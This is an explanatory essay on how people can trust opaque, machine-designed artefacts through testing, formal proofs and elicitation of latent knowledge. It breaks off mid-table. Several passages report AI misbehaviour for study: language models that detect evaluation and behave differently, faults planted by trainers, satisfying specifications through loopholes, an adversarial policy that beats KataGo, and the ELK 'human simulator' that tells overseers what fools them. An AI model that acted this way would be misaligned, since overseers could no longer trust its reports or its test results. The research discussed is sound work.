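If the regulator lets Marta's bank keep its opaque model, she will have to judge it by its results. The same is true of any artefact (anything a machine has designed or trained, such as a circuit or a program) that nobody can explain. Doctors have long judged some drugs this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

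### Trust in a process

Philosophers call the view behind this practice reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and the drinker doesn't have to know how it works.

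Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which go through too many steps for anyone to check. They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Scientists can verify that the code solves the intended equations and validate the results against measurements. They can build several models with different structures and see whether these agree. They can look at how similar methods have performed, and they can ask experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

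Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the account to algorithms in general, but some of this evidence is harder to get for a trained network. Nobody wrote down equations for *u*, the unnamed pattern in Marta's account, so there is nothing to verify the network against. Agreement between models can also mislead if the models all learned from the same records. In the pneumonia research, the readable rule-based model and the logistic regression both learned the misleading asthma pattern. The case for trusting a network therefore rests mostly on validation and its track record.

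Defenders of opaque systems in medicine add that explanations have often been a worse guide than results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this theory was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate system because nobody can explain it puts its patients at risk to satisfy a preference for explanations.

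### Objections to each step

The reliabilist case for using an opaque artefact has four steps:

1. We are entitled to trust a process that is usually right.
2. Tests and past results can show that a process is usually right, even if nobody knows how it works.
3. A process that has usually been right will continue to be so in similar circumstances.
4. If we are entitled to trust a result, we are entitled to act on it.

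Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most philosophers start from, objects to calling a program reliable because it is usually right. If the police used a face-recognition program that almost always identified the right suspect, he thinks even one misidentification would be serious enough for us to stop calling it reliable. Taken strictly, that standard would also disqualify every eyewitness and detective. But he is right that an error rate doesn't measure how bad the errors are. A program that accuses one innocent person in 10,000 has the same error rate as one that misspells one name in 10,000.

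Tests can show that a process is usually right only if the tests themselves are reliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. It starts by placing residents at random, so a faulty random-number generator would ruin the results even if the rest of the program were perfect. They say researchers should be able to give reasons for trusting each check they rely on, but admit they don't know where this chain of reasons ends. In practice it often ends with something anyone can observe, such as whether a borrower repaid. It is much less clear where it ends when nobody can measure the outcome directly.

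Someone also has to decide what counts as failing a test. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people who evaluate and monitor language models rely on categories they can specify, such as deception or manipulation. A model could pass all their tests and still cause a kind of harm that nobody had thought to define.

The third step depends on which circumstances count as similar. An account of how something works usually helps us judge this. An engineer who knows that steel cables hold up a bridge will worry about rust but not about the colour of the paint. Without such an account, she has to guess which differences matter.

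In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, Durán and Karin Jongsma accept that trusting a result isn't enough to justify acting on it. A doctor may have every reason to believe a program's prediction that surgery would give a patient another year of life, but the patient may still prefer not to have the surgery.

### A circuit that nobody designed

The trouble with "similar circumstances" is easiest to see in an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson presented in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he used a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. He wanted the circuit to give a steady high voltage for one of two tones, at 1 and 10 kilohertz, and a steady low voltage for the other. He allowed only 100 cells and no clock, although each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds and one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands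 of times longer. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

Thompson left the design to a program that imitates evolution:

1. The program generated 50 random settings for the 100 cells, each a string of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each setting onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between them.
3. It kept the best setting and produced 49 new ones by combining the more successful settings and flipping a few bits.
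4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant five volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no faults.

He then fixed the outputs of cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit needed to work. It needed only 32. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed their values. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

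Engineers who later examined the circuit never found out how it measured time. It seemed completely inactive during each input pulse, but within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end it responded correctly to how long the pulse had been. The engineers couldn't reproduce this in a simulation or with separate components.

The circuit worked perfectly within about five degrees of 31°C, the temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Moving the best circuit to a different part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent. It also worked less well on another chip of the same type.

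An engineer might have thought to test the circuit at different temperatures, but she would have had little reason to test it on different parts of the chip, because conventional digital designs are meant to work the same anywhere on it. This circuit had come to depend on small physical differences that nobody had considered part of its operating conditions.

Thompson's proposed solution was to score each circuit on how well it worked across about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures and voltages. This didn't require anyone to understand the circuit. He thought it would probably produce a more robust circuit, but he couldn't be certain, since no one can test every combination of conditions.

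Some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which a five-second test won't reveal. The engineers who examined Thompson's circuit couldn't explain it as a whole, but they found that it returned to the same fixed state each time the input went high. This partial understanding was enough to show that a fault that built up slowly was very unlikely.

### Radio chips that look random

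Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses AI to design radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. Engineers traditionally assemble the metal structures on such a chip from a few standard shapes. The group instead divides an area into small squares and uses a program to select which ones to fill with metal. A grid of 18 by 18 squares allows about 10⁹⁷ layouts, and the resulting designs look a bit like QR codes. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses deep learning and produces designs in minutes.

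Sengupta said of AI-generated chip designs in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Princeton University (2025) describes the layouts as defying intuition but outperforming conventional chips. In USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), Hashemi, an engineer from another group who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he can't yet explain why his student's computer-generated designs are better than his own.

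According to Live Science, the chips that Sengupta's team manufactured performed better than existing designs, but many of the designs the program generated didn't work. The program is therefore unreliable on its own. Engineers can still use it as part of a reliable process, because they can simulate and measure each design before they rely on it.

Measurement can also cover much more of what these metal structures will encounter than it could for a language model, which people give an endless variety of prompts. At normal signal strengths, a structure's response to a mixture of frequencies is the sum of its responses to each one. An engineer who measures the response across the whole band therefore knows how the structure will respond to nearly any signal in it. She still has to check for the effects of heat and ageing, and for variation between chips.

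Opacity is a bigger problem for engineers when a design fails. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, say there is no established way to find out what went wrong or how to fix it. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe 22 layouts as ordinary circuits without software tools. It traced the connections correctly in all 22. Its predictions of electrical behaviour had roughly the right shape, but they placed features about 16 per cent too low in frequency on the layouts optimised by a program. It also misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 gigahertz.

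The model then tried to repair seven designs that had missed their targets. It could change at most twelve squares in each and run five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. Zhou and Sengupta checked the repairs only in simulation, not on manufactured chips. Even so, their results suggest that some of these layouts are easier to understand than they look, and that people may find a useful description of an artefact after they have started using it.

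Designers may also be able to choose how strange a layout is. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites a recent paper by Sengupta's group on designing amplifiers with a controllable style, from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive". A company that expected to repair its chips often might accept somewhat lower performance to get a classical layout.

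### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an artefact passes every test. If it fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 series of *n* tests would finish without a failure.

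After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be much lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses would take three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

The calculation holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose a company writes 100 questions and tests 30 versions of each. If its model responds the same way to every version of a question, the company has in effect run 100 tests rather than 3,000, and the limit is 3 per cent.

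Choosing a design by its test results causes a similar problem. Suppose a program generates 1,000 designs, each of which fails 2 per cent of the time, and engineers test each one 300 times. About two of the designs will pass every test by luck. Using the rule, the engineers would conclude that these designs fail at most 1 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 2 per cent. They should therefore test the designs that passed again on new cases. Likewise, the scores that Thompson's program used to select a circuit were weaker evidence than the tests he ran afterwards.

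The rule also assumes that conditions in use will match those in the tests. Suppose engineers test an evolved circuit 3,000 times in a laboratory at 31°C without a failure. They then install it outdoors, where one use in 200 happens in heat that always makes it fail. It will fail 5,000 times in a million uses, five times the supposed limit. They could avoid this by drawing their tests at random from real uses, as long as those uses didn't change later. If a bank's customers change, or the company updates its model, part of the old record no longer applies.

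### When someone looks for the failure

Random tests are a poor guide to how a system will perform when someone is looking for cases where it fails. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, had played millions of games against itself. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it, and that program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, though amateurs could beat it easily. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring around a group of the other program's stones and then capturing the ring, because KataGo didn't recognise that the ring was in danger. People could learn to beat KataGo the same way.

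KataGo's long record hadn't revealed this weakness because normal opponents had little reason to play that way. Researchers later tried several defences, including training on such positions and using a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still win.

A system's record against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against a determined one, who needs to find only one weakness and can then use it repeatedly. A bank faces this problem if applicants learn how to raise *u*, and so does any company whose chatbot attracts people who want to misuse it. The company can pay skilled testers to attack the system before release, but if they fail, it learns only that they didn't find a weakness in the time they had. A guarantee that covered every case would be better, but it may not be available.

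Some language models also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use. Inspecting a model can't always make up for this, because someone who trains it may be able to plant a fault that inspectors won't find.

### From "works" to "beneficial"

Even a test conducted honestly may measure the wrong thing. A network that had learned the asthma pattern would have passed a test on old hospital records, because it would have correctly predicted who dies under the usual care. But the hospital wanted to know who could safely go home.

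Some defenders of opaque systems conclude that regulators should approve a system only for the exact task it was tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. That rule would have stopped the hospital from using a death predictor to decide whom to send home, but someone would still have to decide which task was worth doing.

To call an artefact beneficial, we have to name the outcome, the people affected, the comparison and the period of time. Marta's bank might say that its model works, while a regulator who asked whether it was beneficial would need to know more:

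| | What the bank has tested | What the regulator would also need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether borrowers defaulted | What happened to people it refused, and to people who struggled to repay |
| People | Past borrowers | All applicants, and the families who depend on them |
| Comparison | Lending to everybody | The best readable model, or the bank's own loan officers |
| Time | The length of a loan | Long enough to see the effects of debt or of going without a loan |

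The bank's test was also limited to past borrowers, whom the bank had accepted by some earlier method. The bank doesn't know whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it can't tell how often the new model would be wrong about similar applicants. To find out, it would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse.

A randomised trial is the best way to compare two methods. The bank could assign each application at random to the opaque model or the best readable one. The two groups of applicants would then differ only by chance, even in ways that nobody has a name for, so randomisation is especially useful when the relevant concepts may be missing. If defaults were lower in one group by more than chance could easily explain, the bank could conclude that the choice of model had caused the difference.

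Such a trial has to be large. If 6 per cent of one model's loans default and 5 per cent of the other's do, the bank would need about 8,000 loans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The result would also be an average, so it could hide harm to a minority of applicants if the model helped most of them. The bank could report separate results for men and women or for different age groups, but not for a minority who had nothing in common that anyone had noticed.

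A trial of a medical program should include the doctors who use it. Critics of opaque programs argue that a less accurate program that doctors can understand may do patients more good, because doctors can interpret its advice and tell when to ignore it. Their opponents reply that more patients will die if the program is less accurate. A trial might settle this argument if it compared the health of patients whose doctors used each program, and not just how often each program was right.

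Developers can also limit the damage from faults that their tests miss by releasing an artefact in stages. Suppose a medical program seriously harms one patient in 2,000. A trial on 100 patients would probably miss the fault, because there is only about a 5 per cent chance that any of them would be harmed. If 6,000 patients use the program in the next stage, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be harmed, and on average three will be. Releasing it to a million patients at once would harm about 500. Harm reveals the fault only if someone notices it and traces it to the program, which is harder when patients are already ill.

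A staged release works only if each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear. If the program causes harm that takes five years to develop and each stage lasts six months, everyone may be using it before the first case appears. The developer must also be able to withdraw the program. Marta's bank could switch back to its old model in an afternoon and reconsider the people it had refused, though some of them would have lost a house or a business by then. A hospital couldn't switch back so easily if it had dismissed the radiologists who used to do the work.

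## Judging an opaque artefact by proofs that can be checked

A hospital that has dismissed its radiologists would like to know in advance that a program will never make a certain kind of mistake. Tests can rarely show this, because there are nearly always too many cases to try. A proof sometimes can, even if nobody understands the artefact, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

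### Checking a sorting program

Suppose a machine has written a program that sorts lists of numbers, and nobody can follow how it works. A clerk can still check any result by confirming that no number is smaller than the one before it, and that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If both are true, the result is correct, however the program produced it.

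This protects her from one bad result at a time, which is enough if she can reject it and sort the list some other way. A program that steers an aircraft needs more than this, so engineers want a certificate that covers every input in advance. A certificate is evidence, supplied with an artefact, that a simple checker can verify mechanically.

Some sorting programs can be proved correct with a short set of tests. In one kind, each step compares the numbers in two fixed positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For lists of three, the program might compare the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. Swapping never adds or loses a number, so only the order needs checking. There are infinitely many lists of three numbers, but if the program correctly sorts the eight that contain only zeros and ones, it will sort all the others too.

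Eight tests are enough because a program that fails on any list also fails one of them. Suppose it leaves 7 ahead of 4 in some list. If every number below 5 is replaced with 0 and every other number with 1, the program moves the zeros and ones just as it moved the original numbers, so it leaves a 1 ahead of a 0 and fails that test. For lists of 16 numbers, the checker needs 65,536 tests, compared with 21 trillion possible orders, and nobody has to know why the swaps come in that sequence.

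### A small checker for any proof

Few programs are simple enough for that trick, so the certificate usually has to be a proof in a language that a computer can check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing such proofs. A person or a machine writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why, so people can accept one from a source they don't trust.

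Code that runs without errors can still fail a strict proof check. *AXLE* (2026) describes a set of tools for Lean that reject proofs that contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, or that assume anything beyond Lean's standard axioms. The proof must also match a separate file that states what it was supposed to prove.

These proofs can be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* mentions an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026, Anthropic's agents spent 11 days producing about 13 million lines to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The auditor from earlier would need about two working years to read those 13 million lines at one line a second.

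### Does a proof have to be one that people can follow?

Mathematicians argued about this long before Lean. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it only 11 years later. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that any such map containing one of these arrangements could be turned into a smaller map that also needed five colours. There is therefore no smallest such map, so no map needs five colours. The computer took about 1,200 hours, and no person could repeat its work by hand.

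Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that accepting the four-colour theorem changed what mathematical knowledge is. Until then a proof had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it and check that it was right. Belief in this theorem rested partly on something more like an experiment, in which a computer ran and produced a certain output. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian called Simon. Mathematicians check his proofs at first, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long to write out, and they accept these results because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that trusting the computer had the same form, although we have better grounds for it.

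Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, computers changed how mathematicians check proofs, not what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that anyone who accepts a long hand calculation also relies on the belief that somebody did it correctly.

Teller seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko was right that a reader's evidence now includes a claim about a machine. That evidence can improve, as it did in 2005 when Georges Gonthier used the proof assistant Coq to check the whole four-colour theorem. Unlike Simon's admirers, readers then had a small general checker that people had used on many other problems, and they had to trust only that checker instead of programs written for this one problem.

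### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families of results, according to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), which surveys the ideas in 38 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

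Outside checks have so far covered only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the collection to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Other mathematicians have begun to build on the formal results. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) uses OpenAI's Lean versions of three lemmas.

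Reviews of OpenAI's other mathematical work mostly favour the conclusions but find more fault with the details. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking program, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints, although the main conclusions survived. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of ten results from August and reports no confirmed error in a main result. One reviewer withdrew an objection because text-extraction software had dropped a bar from over a symbol, changing the probability of failure into the probability of success.

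### Schwartz's question

Some of the October manuscripts are nearly unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician quotes a senior colleague as saying that one of them "would have gone straight into the bin" if a journal had sent it to him. The Lean proofs can be clumsy too. Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, across 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects, 40 per cent of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent in Lean's main library.

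Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, argues that scientists should get used to neural networks they cannot fully interpret. Such networks are better than physicists' own methods at identifying top quarks from their decay products. Researchers can extract a few simple measures from a network, but the network always outperforms those measures alone, and Schwartz thinks its value lies in that difference. He regards the demand for explanations in human terms as anthropocentric and suggests that machines may use concepts that people will never understand. He was replying partly to Mario Krenn and colleagues, who hold that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person.

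Schwartz is right that people can establish a result without understanding why it holds. Physicists can test a network on simulated collisions where they know the answer, and Lean can check a proof that nobody has read. But in both cases people understand the claim. They know what a top quark is and what it means to colour a map. If a machine proved a theorem about concepts that nobody could grasp, Lean would confirm that the proof was valid, but people still wouldn't know what the theorem meant.

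### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The kernel "only checks proofs, not statements", in the words of *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Suppose a company asks for a sorting program with a proof of this statement:

for every list, no number in the output is smaller than the one before it

Suppose a company asks a machine for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. The machine could supply a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is correct and the kernel accepts it.

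Definitions can go wrong in the same way. If the file defined "list" as a list with at most one number, the statement could include both conditions and a program that did nothing would still satisfy it. A false assumption is worse, because anything can be proved from it. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, caught a false assumption in one of its own drafts that would have left the main theorem true but empty. Machines also exploit loose wording that people wrote. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a model that refuted a conjecture about networks of points by using a network with a single point, a case the conjecture was probably never meant to include.

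Experts make mistakes in formalising theorems even when they are looking for them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of 50 recent theorems by hand and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the statements. In seven other cases, the models found that the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

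At least the part people have to read is much shorter than the proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calculates that the statements make up 0.263 per cent of the Lean code for OpenAI's August results. But those 38 statements rely on 218 definitions written for the purpose, and a reader has to compare each with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field had done this. In another project, described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code, and people, including an author of the original theorem, checked the final statement and every definition it relies on.

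One of the October manuscripts concerns a two-dimensional object, but *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Lean version leaves out the requirement of two dimensions. OpenAI discloses this in its documentation, but a reader who saw only that the result had a Lean proof would not know.

A Lean proof may also fail to support the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 those factors give −1, but the expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The Lean proof established the statement but not the written argument.

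They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the written proof is stronger than its counterpart in Lean. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. The written version may be an unfaithful explanation, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1.

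### Proofs about systems that act

A proof about a program that controls something physical must cover the program's effects on its surroundings as well as the program itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable by stating precisely what the system must do or must never do. A verifier then supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

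Imagine an opaque program that decides each day how much water to release from behind a 10-metre dam:

- **World model.** Tomorrow's level is today's level plus inflow minus release. Inflow is at most 3 metres a day, and the gates can release up to 3 metres.
- **Specification.** The level must never exceed 10 metres.
- **Verifier.** If today's level is *L*, the release must be at least *L* − 7.

Tomorrow's level is then at most *L* + 3 − (*L* − 7) = 10. If the level starts at 10 metres or below, it never rises above 10 metres. A simple filter can enforce the rule by increasing any release that is too small, so nobody needs to know how the program decides.

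The proof fails if a storm brings 5 metres of water in a day. If the released water floods a village downstream, the proof still holds, because the specification doesn't mention the village. A proof about Thompson's evolved circuit would also have failed if engineers had based it on the usual model of a digital chip, in which cells can't affect the output if they have no path to it.

### What people have proved about neural networks

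The filter avoids the need to prove anything about the program inside. Proving something about a neural network itself is harder. One method follows ranges of values through the network. If a neuron computes 2*x* − *y*, with *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. This single calculation covers infinitely many inputs. But the ranges widen from layer to layer, because the method ignores how values depend on each other. It would calculate that *x* − *x* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, when it is always zero. Better methods keep track of some of these dependencies but need more computation.

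In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a more exact method on 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the networks they tested would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. They also found a case in which one network broke a different rule. By 2022, tools in an annual competition could handle an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But they proved much less about it, only that very small changes to particular photographs wouldn't change its answer.

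Opacity can also make proofs require more computation. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest number from a short list. They could always prove a bound by running every possible input. Shorter proofs required some understanding of how the network worked and usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. People may therefore need interpretability research to prove such a bound for a network with too many possible inputs to run.

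### Writing down "beneficial"

Besides their size, language models present a problem of definition. Engineers can define "nearly the same photograph" by how far each pixel may change, but nobody has a comparable definition of "nearly the same request", "manipulation" or "good advice". Andrew Dickson raises a similar objection about world models in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that many of the threats people fear most involve things nobody can model in enough detail, such as the effect of a given DNA sequence on a human body.

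Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a specification only has to rule out particular harms in a particular job, as the dam's does, rather than capture everything good. The world model can also allow for uncertainty by including several rival theories, and the certificate can put an upper limit on the probability of harm. If the dam's engineers allowed for repeated inflows of 5 metres, the verifier would find no safe plan with gates that release only 3 metres, and the engineers would know to build bigger gates before the storm.

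Checkable proofs are a good answer where people already know which harms to exclude and have reliable equations, as they do for dams and the metal structures on radio chips. They are a much weaker answer for harms that nobody has thought to define.

Supporters have also tried to relax the demand for proof. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, and colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would weigh rival theories of the world, estimate how likely another system's proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. This could cover situations that nobody had written equations for, but the estimate would come from another opaque network, and somebody would still have to define harm.

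The clearest progress in 2026 has been in producing proofs. By November, Anthropic could repeat its 11-day work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. Progress in checking specifications has been less impressive. Qiu and colleagues asked six models to judge, in 197 cases, whether a Lean statement matched its original. The best model was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for answering "no" every time. The 83 per cent figure is uncertain because another AI model supplied most of the reference answers and a person reviewed only the doubtful ones.

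Marta's bank could reasonably look for a proof that changing an applicant's name never changes their score, but it couldn't get one that a loan would leave the applicant better off, because nobody can define that condition precisely. Some researchers propose having machines argue such questions in front of a human judge instead.

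## Judging consequences that people cannot assess unaided

Nobody can define precisely what it would mean for a loan to leave Marta better off, but the bank could at least ask her in five years. Some plans don't allow even that kind of check. Suppose an AI system designs a microbe that eats the plastic in the oceans and recommends releasing it. Biologists would learn little about the open sea from a trial in a tank, and a staged release wouldn't help much, because nobody could collect the microbes again. Nobody could prove the plan safe either, since biologists have no reliable equations for marine life and can't list every harm to marine life that the plan must avoid.

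### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that people can't judge such plans by inspecting them. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known pessimists about advanced AI, and he has in mind a system that is much better than people in the field where it is working. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The system considers options that people wouldn't think of, so they can't go through the possibilities themselves.
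2. Its plan takes effect in the real world, which is huge and which people only partly understand.
3. If the plan achieves something that people couldn't achieve alone, it relies on facts that the system worked out and they don't know.
4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.

He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know.

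The first step is true but matters less than it seems. A mathematician doesn't need to know which proofs a machine tried and rejected, because the proof checker Lean can verify the one the machine produced. This kind of check doesn't work for the microbe, because no fixed set of rules determines what will happen in the sea.

The conclusion is also too demanding if it means that people must foresee every effect, which they have never done even for their own plans. The engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators in the 1930s knew how their machines worked, but chemists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. People only need to rule out effects bad enough to make them reject a plan.

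Even that is hard if the planner wants to mislead them. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan made by an untrustworthy person as clever as they are. But his argument is about people who inspect a plan using only their own knowledge. If the system can predict what the microbe will do, people might be able to get the system to tell them.

### The diamond in the vault

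Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is difficult in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches for the actions whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

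People can follow a plan such as closing the door, but not one with thousands of small movements. Such a plan might protect the diamond, or it might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The predicted video would look just as good either way.

To predict the video correctly after such tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, so it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers truthfully in harder ones.

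At least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
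| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the case of the skilled thief, where people can't supply the right answer because the video fools them. Mistakes in the training answers would make the problem worse by favouring the simulator. If people got 20 cases out of 10,000 wrong, the simulator would match all 10,000 answers and the translator only 9,980.

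Christiano and colleagues think they could probably manage such mistakes, for example by having another AI point out what people might have missed. They worry more that even perfect answers wouldn't favour the translator.

### Why an honest reporter is hard to specify

An honest reporter has to match the predictor's concepts to ours. If the predictor stored a list of what was at each point in the room, the reporter could search it for the diamond. If the predictor represented only atoms, the reporter would need a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about a messier case, in which the predictor's workings don't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept.

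The translator may therefore become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the simulator needs only a model of how people think, which stays the same size. If that model takes 10 million numbers to describe, a translator that takes 1 million is simpler than the simulator, but one that takes 50 million is more complicated.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator, and look for any conceivable case in which each would fail:

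| Proposed remedy | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
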